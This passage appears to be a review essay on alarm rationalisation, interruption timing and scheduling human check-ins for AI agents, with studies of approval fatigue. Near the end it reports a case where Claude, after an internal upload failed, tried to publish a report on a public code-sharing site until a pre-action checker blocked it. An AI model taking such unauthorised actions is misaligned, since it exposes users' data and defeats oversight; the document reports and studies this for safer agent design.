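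To reach such rates, plants have to justify each alarm, a process they call *rationalisation*. A team that includes operators records why each alarm exists and how urgent it is. The standards define an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. If nobody can name the action, the message belongs on a display or in a log.

The team can begin with what the IChemE Safety Centre calls "bad actors", the few alarms that most often repeat needlessly. Fixing ten of these may remove a large part of the load for little work. A thorough review takes much longer and can go wrong. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this without reducing operators' awareness of the plant.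 A message that is useless as an alarm may still inform operators, so whoever removes it should check where else operators can see the information.

Several technical remedies reduce the number of alarms without removing any from the list:

- **Deadband.** A battery reading that wavers between 19.8 and 20.2 percent crosses a 20 percent limit again and again, which engineers call chattering. With a deadband of two points, the alarm starts below 20 percent and resets only above 22, so it sounds once. The definition of a flood has a deadband too. A flood starts above ten alarms in ten minutes but ends only when the rate drops below five.
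- **Delay.** The system waits to see whether the condition lasts. If the robot with 513 false triggers an hour had to find a low index in five checks running, chance alone would produce a false trigger only once in five or six hours. In practice errors persist from one second to the next, so the improvement would be smaller. The delay costs four seconds, which is nothing for a robot at a fence but too long for one about to hit a pedestrian.
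- **Grouping.** One message replaces many that share a cause, such as "All twenty robots have lost their connection". The software needs a rule for recognising the shared cause, and the message should let the operator open the list, in case one robot has a different problem.
- **Suppression.** The system holds back an alarm that has no meaning in the current state, such as "robot not moving" while the robot is charging. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. The time limit matters, because an alarm that someone silenced on Monday and forgot is a miss waiting to happen on Friday.

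A designer can estimate the effect of these changes before introducing them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests using the past month's or year's alarms to work out what operators would have received under the new settings. For the delivery robots, the designer would count the messages that would disappear, then check whether the message for each stop that needed an operator would still have gone out, and how much later.

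## Choosing the moment to explain or interrupt

The operator could hear about robot 12's missing customer a minute later without much harm, but a warning that comes a minute late may be useless. The right moment depends partly on the event and partly on what the person is doing. Research on self-driving cars has mostly studied the event, while research on office work has focused on the person's activity.

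### Before the car acts, or after

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether a self-driving car should explain an unexpected action before or after it. Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, published preliminary results from eight people, and Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, reported the full experiment with 32. Each person sat in a simulator for four drives of six to eight minutes. Three times per drive the car did something unexpected, such as changing lanes or taking another route. The drives differed in what a voice told the person:

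- nothing;
- an explanation 7 seconds before the car acted, such as "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead";
- an explanation within 1 second after it acted, such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes";
- an explanation in advance with a request for permission, such as "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

Among the first eight people, trust averaged 5.9 out of 7 with the early explanation and 5.6 in each of the other three drives. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Haspiel and colleagues declined to draw conclusions. Later papers have overstated this result. *TimelyTale*, for example, cites the eight-person study as finding that early explanations increase trust. The eight were probably also among the 32, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

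In the full experiment, people trusted the car significantly more when it explained itself in advance than in any of the other three drives. They also preferred the car that explained in advance to the silent car and the one that asked permission. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between drives, although workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so it had little room to fall.

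Explaining was not enough by itself, because when Du and colleagues averaged the early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with silence. They also say they confirmed their prediction that people would prefer early explanations to late ones, but they report significant differences in preference only in comparisons with silence and with the permission request.

People thought the car that asked for permission was less intelligent than the one that announced its plans, but when they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, the two did about equally well. The ranking form described each method in words, so people may have ranked the idea of being consulted more highly than they would have ranked the experience alone.

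The design is weakened by using different events for each kind of explanation. The early explanations covered an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam and an approaching police car. The late ones covered a parked police car, a truck that had stopped abruptly and a road hazard. People may trust a car less after it dodges a stopped truck than after it slows down behind an oversized vehicle, regardless of the explanation. The researchers balanced the types of event, but to rule this out they would have had to rotate the individual events across the kinds of explanation.

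Still, the result is plausible, because an early explanation gives people time to prepare for a sudden movement. Du and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Koo, Shin and colleagues in which alerts before the car acted also reduced drivers' anxiety. Those drivers were partly in control of the car, so an unannounced action may have alarmed them more than it did the Michigan participants, who had nothing to do.

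A system can also give two explanations, one early and one late. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which early explanations from AI systems helped people anticipate bias and late ones helped them understand what had happened. Giving both brought people's trust closest to the level the system warranted.

### Explaining a takeover request

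An explanation can hinder a driver who has to take over. In an earlier simulator experiment that Du and colleagues discuss, forty drivers went through three takeovers, and half of them received an explanation only after the takeover request. The explanations did not change their acceptance of the car or raise their trust in it, but these drivers felt more strongly that they had understood the reasons for the takeovers. After a takeover caused by roadworks, trust fell in the group with explanations. Perhaps those drivers had learned that the car could not cope with ordinary roadworks, in which case trusting it less was reasonable.

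According to Bairy and colleagues, that explanation came 14 seconds after the request, and they cite the study as evidence that such a delay can improve situation awareness. But the study compared a late explanation with none, so it can't show that the delay itself helped.

In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (2021), Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues compared early and late explanations. Twenty-three people played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled that they should take over. They did this four times, with different information each time.

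| What the driver heard | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then an explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice 15 seconds before the beep, without a reason | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice and explanation 15 seconds before the beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

People clearly preferred a notice before the beep, but adding an explanation to the notice made no significant difference to its ranking. This may be because drivers who received the explanation early reported feeling almost as rushed as those who received it after the beep, while those who received only the notice felt much less rushed.

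The explanations were long. One described another car's lane changes, included speculation that its driver was ill or drunk, and ended with an instruction to take over. Its 35 words in English take about 14 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute, so after the beep it would have lasted nearly until the construction zone. One participant knew from the beep to take over "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". Eight people also complained that the early version took too long or contained too much.

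Wiehr and colleagues report what drivers felt and preferred, not how well they drove, so the experiment doesn't show that early notice made the takeovers safer. The pandemic closed the university before they could test all 48 people they had planned to. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) gives similar evidence on the value of extra detail. This online study tested eight displays and a version without information on 225 people. The information improved participants' subjective ratings but not their measured situation awareness.

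For a planned takeover, it would be sensible to give a brief notice well ahead, then the signal to act, and to make the full reason available afterwards. None of these experiments tested that exact sequence.

### When there is no time for an early explanation

A car can explain an event in advance only if it can predict it. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 420 metres in 30 seconds. A map may show a construction zone at that distance, but as Wiehr and colleagues point out, no car can predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. They suggest that cars could warn one another about erratic drivers, although the first car to meet such a driver would get no warning. Robert, one of the Michigan researchers, likewise said in a university announcement that advance explanations would depend on better information about roads and traffic.

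Many takeovers leave less time than the Michigan experiment's 7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, cited by Wiehr and colleagues, found that drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and took about 3 seconds to react. A driver who waited for a 4-second explanation to finish would have only about 2.4 seconds left. Wang's drivers may have waited in this way, since they started steering later after the longest message.

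Bairy and colleagues tried to find out how much warning people need to follow the shortest possible instruction. Seventeen people played a computer game in which they moved between three lanes to collect coins of the colour named by a word at the top of the screen. The word changed from time to time, and players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on a new one. The researchers take this as support for their earlier prediction that people need about 3 seconds.

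That figure is a starting point, but not a safe minimum. The experiment didn't compare different amounts of warning. An average also doesn't show how long the slow responses took, and a designer needs a lead time that is long enough for nearly everyone. In a simpler task with arrow keys, the average ranged from 1.2 seconds for the up key to 3.16 seconds for the down key, so the choice of button can matter as much as the instruction. The game's figure may also include time spent waiting for a coin of the right colour to appear.

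When a hazard is sudden, the system should act or call for action at once and explain only after the danger has passed. A late explanation may do little for trust, but it doesn't delay the response.

### How often people want an explanation

Passengers disagree widely about which events need explaining. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 18 people 38 short driving videos and asked them to imagine being passengers in a self-driving car. After each video, participants rated the need for an explanation from 1 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 across videos, so the perceived need clearly depended on the situation.

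But the ratings for each video had an average standard deviation of 2.97, slightly more than the roughly 2.87 expected if people picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random. Raters agreed most about a video with a sudden brake (standard deviation 2.11) and least about one in which the car gradually sped up (3.41).

Shen and colleagues also examined which factors correlated with a greater need for an explanation. The strongest were how attentively the person had watched (0.19) and whether the video showed a near crash (0.18). Both correlations are weak, as a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. Pedestrians and stop signs had almost no relationship with the need for an explanation. People classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18 percent lower than those classed as cautious.

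To find the moments within a video, the team had five other people go through 1,103 clips of braking events. Each person marked when an explanation was needed and scored how necessary it was from 0 to 1. The team assumed that every clip contained at least one such moment, so the data can't show how often drives need no explanation.

They then trained software to recognise these moments from four seconds of video. They measured the probability that it would score a random moment that needed an explanation above a random one that did not, where guessing would average 0.5. The software reached 0.63 to 0.68, depending on how high a necessity score counted as a need. Their random baseline reached 0.54 to 0.58 on the same test, so the real improvement is modest. Predictions were best for the most necessary explanations, which are also the ones people agree about.

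### Passengers who could ask

For *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues took 29 people on a real 14.8-kilometre route of city streets and faster roads, again with a hidden driver. Passengers could read, eat, use their phones or do nothing, and they said "now" whenever they wanted an explanation.

They asked 4.5 times on average in half an hour, or about once every seven minutes, but few of them were close to that average. Two people never asked, four asked more than ten times, and one asked 19 times. A car that spoke every seven minutes would annoy the people who never asked and leave those who asked often with unanswered questions.

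Most requests concerned stopping, slowing down, turning or changing lanes. They clustered at big junctions and where the car moved from one type of road to another. Passengers always wanted to know what the car was doing, and about half of the time they also wanted the reason, most often a traffic light or other traffic. This was an ordinary drive without emergencies, so the requests are weak evidence of what people want to know when something goes wrong.

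Passengers asked most often when they were relaxing or looking out of the window, and less often when they were reading or using a phone. Shen's attentive viewers showed the same tendency. People who watch the road notice more that puzzles them, such as the car slowing down, so they have more to ask about. This complicates the idea that a car can stay quiet when its passenger can see the road. It also makes requests a poor guide to who needs an explanation, because software trained only on them would speak most to passengers who were already watching and least to those who had lost track of the journey.

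### Predicting requests

Kim and colleagues trained several models to predict these requests. The best one used the car's motion, speed and controls, along with the passenger's pulse and skin response, measured by a wristband. Its balanced accuracy was 86.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the share of moments needing an explanation that the model identifies and the share of other moments that it correctly classifies as not needing one. The first share was 74 percent, so the second was about 99 percent.

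Because fewer than 5 percent of the moments needed an explanation, roughly a quarter of the moments the model chose would be wrong, despite its high accuracy. In an hour, it would correctly pick out about two minutes and wrongly pick out about 40 seconds. Without the wristband, balanced accuracy fell only to 84.3 percent, which is encouraging because few passengers will want to wear one.

The model would probably be less accurate for new passengers. The researchers never split the data from a single request between training and testing, but they could put different requests from the same passenger in each. The model could therefore learn the habits of the few people who asked constantly. The researchers also counted the five seconds before and after each request as a moment of need, so some of the model's success may come from detecting that a passenger was already speaking, which is too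 late to be useful.

The car's movements may indicate when a passenger is likely to be curious, but not whether the passenger is free to listen. Hamid and colleagues cite research showing that vehicle data alone cannot identify suitable moments to speak. A sharp turn might prompt a question from someone looking out of the window but only disturb someone on a work call.

### Four ways to time an interruption

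McFarlane's four methods differ in what sets the moment of interruption: the sender (immediate), a timetable (scheduled), a go-between (mediated) or the recipient (negotiated). McFarlane tested the methods on 36 people who played a computer game while a second task kept interrupting them. No method was best at everything. People generally did best when they could negotiate, but they didn't always deal with the interruption promptly, so this method suits messages that can safely wait a little. For example, if the message about robot 12 were only a small mark on the map, an operator absorbed in a difficult crossing might leave it unopened for ten minutes.

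Mediated interruption avoids that risk only if the software can tell what the person is doing. Software that a remote operator steers through can detect exactly when the steering stops, but a car's software has to infer from a passenger's posture or gaze whether a phone call is nearly over.

### Waiting for a break in the task

The best-supported advice on timing is to interrupt people between tasks. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) used the structure of a task to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. A good moment might be between finishing one part of an edit and starting the next. People found interruptions at the predicted good moments less annoying and frustrating than those at the bad ones.

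Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, gave people the same interrupting tasks either during their main tasks or between them. Interruptions during a task made it take 3 to 27 percent longer, doubled the number of errors and increased annoyance by 31 to 106 percent. The effect varies widely because some tasks, such as skimming a page, are much easier to resume than others, such as adding a column of figures.

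These experimenters knew the tasks in advance, but Iqbal and Bailey (2008), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks*, built software that had to find the breaks itself. It detected breaks reasonably well but struggled to tell large ones from small ones. People were still less frustrated and reacted to notifications faster when the software held the notifications until a break. Messages related to the current work suited smaller breaks, while unrelated messages could wait for larger breaks.

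A natural break may be only part of the benefit, since the 20-second delay in *When2Talk* helped even without one.

### Batches, and no messages at all

People who receive many unrelated messages may not have enough breaks for all of them. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which an app delivered 237 phone users' notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who received three batches a day were in a better mood and felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than people who received notifications as usual.

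Turning notifications off altogether brought few of these benefits. People who received none were more anxious and more afraid of missing something. They couldn't tell from the silence whether a message was waiting, whereas someone who expects a batch at one o'clock can stop wondering until then. The hospital doctor who kept thinking about blood tests had a similar complaint.

The results are based on people's reports of how they felt, and most phone notifications are less important than a stuck robot. For routine information, though, the experiment supports sending predictable summaries rather than constant updates or none at all. Anything that can't wait several hours needs a separate channel, or people will start checking between summaries.

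### AI assistants that offer help

Programming assistants now have to make the same choice. Older ones wait for a question, while proactive ones offer help unasked. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers try three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second started conversations based on what the programmer was doing in the editor. The third did this too, but also showed where it was working and kept its messages next to the relevant code.

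Programmers worked more efficiently with proactive help than with an assistant they had to ask, but the proactive help also disrupted their work. The assistant's visible presence and context reduced the disruption. A person who can see that an assistant is working on a particular function has some warning of what it is about to raise, much as the early notice prepared Wiehr's drivers for the beep.

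*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers, in which an AI assistant made 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality. Developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions made at boundaries in the work, such as just after they had committed a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62 percent of those made in the middle of a task, for example after they had declined an edit.

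This finding agrees with the laboratory studies of task boundaries, but timing may not be the whole explanation. A developer who has just rejected the assistant's edit has a reason to ignore its next suggestion. Finished code is also easier to criticise usefully than half-written code, so the suggestions may have been better after a commit. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to hold back a random half of the mid-task suggestions and show them at the next boundary.

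An assistant can also wait too long to interrupt. Pointing out a mistaken assumption saves the most work if the assistant does it before the programmer has spent an afternoon writing code that relies on it.

### Now, or at the next break

A system can weigh these costs for each message. It should interrupt now if

*c* × *w* > *I*(now) − *I*(break)

Here *c* is the loss from each minute's delay, *w* is the number of minutes until the next break, and the two *I* terms are the losses from interrupting now and at the break. The rule applies to messages the system has already decided to send.

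An operator is steering one robot and will finish in a minute. As in the earlier example, an interruption now takes 72 seconds of the operator's time. At the break, the operator has no task to resume, so the message takes only the 4 seconds needed to read it, which is 68 seconds less. Suppose each minute of delay is as bad as losing 24 seconds of the operator's time when a customer is missing, and 600 seconds when a robot is stopped in the road.

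| | Customer missing | Robot stopped in the road |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting one minute | 24 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Extra cost of interrupting now | 68 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Decision | Wait for the break | Interrupt now |
| Longest wait that is worthwhile | 2 minutes 50 seconds | 7 seconds |

The figure of 600 is a guess, but any figure above 68 seconds a minute would justify interrupting now.

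The software often can't predict when the next break will come. It can then hold the message until the longest worthwhile wait has passed and interrupt if no break has come, an approach researchers call *bounded deferral*. For the missing customer, the worst case is 68 seconds lost to the delay and another 68 to the interruption. That is twice the extra time lost by interrupting at once, however long the operator stays busy. If a break comes earlier, waiting for it was the best choice available.

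Delay may also become more harmful over time, for example as a customer's food gets cold, and the deadline should then be shorter. But waiting can also make a message unnecessary, which the rule doesn't account for. If the customer comes down within half a minute, the software can delete the message, and the operator never has to read it.

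## Placing check-ins in long tasks done by AI agents

A late message about a stuck robot wastes a few minutes, but a mistake in a long computer task can do far more harm because later steps build on it. Suppose an AI agent is copying forty scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, which it will then email to the finance office. On the third invoice it misreads 4 July as 7 April, and it swaps the day and month on all the remaining invoices too. A user who checks only when the agent has finished will find 38 wrong rows in a spreadsheet that the agent has already sent.

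If the agent stopped for approval after every invoice, the user would spend the whole time watching and could just as easily type in the dates themselves. The user has to choose where between these extremes to put the *check-ins*, the points at which the agent pauses and asks a person to confirm its work. A check-in is more disruptive than a report because the agent also has to wait until somebody answers.

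### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, one of them similar to the invoice task. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One agent let them take over at any time, but six said this kind of control left them unsure when to check.

People usually dealt with the agent's work in four stages:

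1. **Confirm**: they compared the final result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose**: if it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
3. **Correct**: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo**: they waited while the agent repeated everything from there on.

All 40 trials included the first stage, 35 the second and 33 the third. People missed an error in five trials. Three of these were in a cooking game, where people saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the agent's early mistake because they had expected the agent to correct it later.

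### The expected time of a schedule

The four stages allow a designer to calculate how much time a given set of check-ins will take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + sum over *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* of *Q*(*i*, *m*) × [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *X*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

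where

- *c*(*j*) is the time the user takes to confirm the result after step *j*;
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the agent gets every step from *i* + 1 to *j* right, which is the product of the steps' success rates *p*;
- *m* is the first wrong step;
- *Q*(*i*, *m*) is the probability that the first error falls on step *m*, which is the product of the success rates of the steps before it, times 1 − *p* for step *m* itself;
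- *D*(*i*, *m*) is the time the user takes to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* one by one;
- *X*(*m*) is the time the user takes to explain the correction;
- *R*(*m*, *j*) is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*;
- *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from a verified step *j* to the end, assuming the best choice of every later check.

The second term covers the case where the work is right and the user moves on from step *j*. The sum covers the cases where the user finds the first error at step *m*, the agent redoes the work, and everything up to step *m* − 1 counts as verified.

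The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the task, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop *X* when they search for the best schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter where the checks are.

The last check always comes at the end of the task, so the calculation can work backwards from there, using a method called dynamic programming. It finds the best choice with one step left, uses that to find the best choice with two steps left, and so on to the beginning.

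### A five-step example

The paper gives an example with five steps, whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

With four steps verified, the only possible check is after step 5. Confirming takes 1 unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, which adds 1 unit to inspect it and 1 to redo it, and puts the user back in the same position:

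*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), so *V*(4) = 1.3 ÷ 0.85 = 1.53

With three steps verified, the user can check after step 4 or wait until step 5. Suppose the user waits. Step 4 turns out wrong with probability 0.15, which means one step to inspect and two to redo. Otherwise, step 5 may be the first wrong one, with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, which means two steps to inspect and one to redo:

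*V*(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + *V*(3)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), so *V*(3) = 2.39

Checking after step 4 as well would take 3.06, so it is better to wait. The other rows follow in the same way, with the best choice in bold:

| Verified so far | Next check after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.77 | **7.51** | 8.00 | 8.81 | 9.49 |
| Step 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.90 | 6.14 |
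| Steps 1–2 | | | 3.72 | 3.55 | **3.22** |
| Steps 1–3 | | | | 3.06 | **2.39** |
| Steps 1–4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The user should therefore check after step 2 and again after step 5. The first check comes right after the two least reliable steps. If it shows that step 2 was wrong, only step 1 is verified, and the next check comes after step 3, as shown in the second row.

This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The differences are proportionally smaller when the time common to all three schedules is included. The first run takes 5 units, and corrections add about 1.3 if each takes one unit, so the totals are 13.8, 15.3 and 16.0. The best schedule therefore takes about 14 percent less time than checking only at the end.

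### Longer intervals for more reliable agents

If each of the five steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, the early check is no longer worth making. A single check at the end takes 1.35 units on average, including any repairs, while checking every step takes 5.15.

Long tasks still need checks along the way. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. With all times again equal to 1, checking every step of such a task takes 103 units of time, checking only at the end takes 91, and checking every ten steps takes about 22.

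There is a handy approximation for the best interval when all steps are alike:

steps between checks ≈ √(2*c* ÷ ((1 − *p*) × (*d* + *r*)))

Here *c* is the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step and *r* the time to redo one. When the three times are equal, this reduces to 1 ÷ √(1 − *p*).

| Success rate per step | Best interval | Time for checks and repairs over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
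| 0.9 | 3 steps | About 85 units |
| 0.99 | 10 steps | About 22 units |
| 0.999 | 32 steps | About 6.5 units |

When an agent makes errors a tenth as often, the best interval between check-ins is only about three times as long. If people then give it tasks ten times as long, they will face about three times as many check-ins per task as before.

Zhou and colleagues assumed success rates of 87.5 to 93 percent per step, in line with benchmarks on which agents completed about 30 percent of multi-step tasks. Agents have since improved a great deal. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model completes goal-directed runs lasting several days. The guide gives no success rate per step, but runs that long imply a high one. An agent that finishes half of its 500-step tasks without help must get about 99.86 percent of steps right. At that rate, the checks would be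 about 27 steps apart.

Such an agent may instead make more mistakes and repair them itself. The model excludes this possibility because it treats everything after an error as wrong until the user steps in. A schedule based on raw error rates would therefore include too many checks for an agent that tests its own work. Anthropic recommends having separate copies of the AI model check the work at regular intervals, and says that these tend to do better than a model criticising itself. Only the errors that survive such testing matter for the schedule, and they may also be harder for a person to spot.

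In the model, each step can have its own success rate. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.75 for steps 6 to 9, and the best schedule had more checks there. A designer who knows that an agent struggles with a particular website can therefore choose a better schedule than checking at any fixed interval.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game, in 8, 12 and 16 steps respectively. They did each task twice, once with the model's check-ins and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted the error at the same point both times but changed the content, such as from office supplies to fitness equipment.

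Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks and 265 seconds with only the final check, a saving of 13.5 percent. The saving was 17 percent for shopping, 16 percent for the game and 7 percent for image editing. With intermediate checks, people spent more time in total confirming but less time diagnosing and redoing. Each confirmation was 38 percent quicker because people had fewer steps to consider.

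Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

This pattern follows from how much work an error wastes. An early error wastes nearly the whole run if nobody checks until the end, while a late one wastes only a step or two, and any checks made before it will have found nothing.

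Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most (77 percent) also disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. However, they had no other work to disrupt, and they spent 78 percent of the total time waiting for the agent. A user writing a report in another window loses little time while the agent redoes a step, but loses some to the interruption at each check.

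The 13.5 percent is also probably too high for ordinary use, because the comparison appears to include only runs with an error. At the success rates that the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and on those the extra checks only cost time. (Some runs would contain several errors, which would favour earlier checks.)

The experiment shows that some intermediate checks beat none, but not that the model's number of checks is the best one, because nobody had to confirm every step. The researchers compared other frequencies only by simulation. They placed checks at random with various probabilities, ran each version 5,000 times, and found that both very few and very many checks took longer than the model's schedule. The simulation used the same success rates and four stages as the model, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't test the assumptions behind it.

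One of those assumptions is that people always notice a wrong result when they check it. If a user approves a bad invoice, the model counts all the work so far as correct, so a later search for the error starts too late in the task. In two hotel-booking trials in the first study, people failed to identify an error because it was unclear what counted as wrong. Another assumption is that people who see a wrong result will find the first bad step, which they failed to do in three trials of the cooking game.

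### Checks before irreversible actions

The model measures every mistake by the time needed to correct it. That works for a wrong date in a spreadsheet, but nobody can take back an email that has reached the wrong person. A scheduled check after the email was sent would come too late, however short the interval between checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is, but did not build these into the model.

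The expected-benefit rule for alerts can help identify which actions deserve a check-in. Suppose a check takes the user 30 seconds, 10 to read it and 20 to get back to other work. If the agent is right 99 percent of the time, the check is worth making when a mistake would be worse for the user than losing 30 ÷ 0.01 = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. At 99.9 percent, the threshold rises to over eight hours. At either accuracy, a check is worth making before deleting a company's customer records, but not before ordering a stapler.

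OpenAI and Anthropic give similar advice about when an agent should stop to check in. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the agent to stop only for a significant change in the task's scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that the user must make, or an irreversible or destructive action. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 lists similar reasons: destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and the need for information that only the user has.

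The agent still has to recognise such an action, and nobody can list them all in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when this failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A plan written beforehand would have shown a harmless upload. Separate software that checks each action just before it runs blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user what to do.

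Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup. The same software therefore checks for unsaved changes before it lets Claude run a command that could discard them. In the invoice example, the agent could leave the email as a draft, so that the user's final check still comes before anything is sent.

### What people do with approval requests

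A mandatory check protects users only if they read it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 support this. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and 62 percent of users had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

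People may approve most commands because most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they aren't reading them. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a programming task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

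The testers worked in a test environment where a dangerous command could not damage anything of theirs, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default, called auto mode, that removes most of the requests. But the test environment stayed the same throughout, so it does not easily explain a threefold fall within a session, which resembles what happens to nurses with too many alarms.

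In auto mode, software reviews each command in place of the user. It blocked 89.0 percent of the same dangerous commands, including all but six of those that the testers refused. Having a person review every command as well would therefore have raised the share only to 89.6 percent. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

People read some requests much more critically. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject 39 percent of them. They may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, not because it contains a mistake, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, a plan arrives only once and contains decisions that the user cares about. The user can also correct a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work that would need to be redone.

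If the user catches only 13.6 percent of mistakes, the 30-second check before an irreversible action by a 99-percent-reliable agent saves time on average only when a mistake would set the user back more than six hours. The threshold would be 50 minutes if the user caught every mistake. Users should catch a larger share when there are fewer checks, though Anthropic didn't test how much larger. The company advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode. The Claude Code team still reviews critical changes to its own product by hand, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who interviewed two of its members.

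Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when they see a problem. A study by Anthropic, summarised on the website jc-aiwiki, found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as interrupting more often when something seems unusual.

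The rise in interruptions may be a sign of better supervision, but part of it probably occurs because people who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing its next action and have to interrupt it instead. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

### Agreeing the check-ins in advance

A user can also tell the agent at the start when to check in. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a project lasting several months, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague.

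Many of the extra words were about check-ins. One participant was content to see a human colleague "at our next meeting in 2 weeks". Another asked the AI for a daily update covering the most interesting discoveries, anything that had got stuck and the next day's work, and told it to get in touch at once if it was uncertain. A third told the AI to get its search criteria approved before looking for any literature. Participants feared that an AI would "steamroll right ahead" without such checks, and some also wanted to slow it down so they could keep up.

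These rules combine a periodic daily update, an event-triggered message about uncertainty, and a milestone check-in to approve the search criteria. Unlike Zhou's schedule, they reflect what the user cares about. A formula based only on success rates would not put a check after the search criteria, where a reasonable choice may still not be the one the user wanted.

To place check-ins well, people have to foresee where problems will arise. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the AI should propose likely milestones and ambiguities before it starts, and the user should choose which of them warrant a check-in. They also suggest a small test run. For a literature review, the AI would go through every stage with only a few papers, so that the user could see, for example, that it had no access to an important database. In Zhou's experiment, catching early errors saved the most time, and a test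 run would expose many such errors before the real work began.

Nobody has yet tested these proposals. The participants wrote instructions but never gave them to an agent, so the study shows what people think they need, not whether it works. All 16 worked at the same institution and used AI heavily. They wrote with 2025 models in mind, so some of their distrust may be out of date.

### A status view that people consult when they choose

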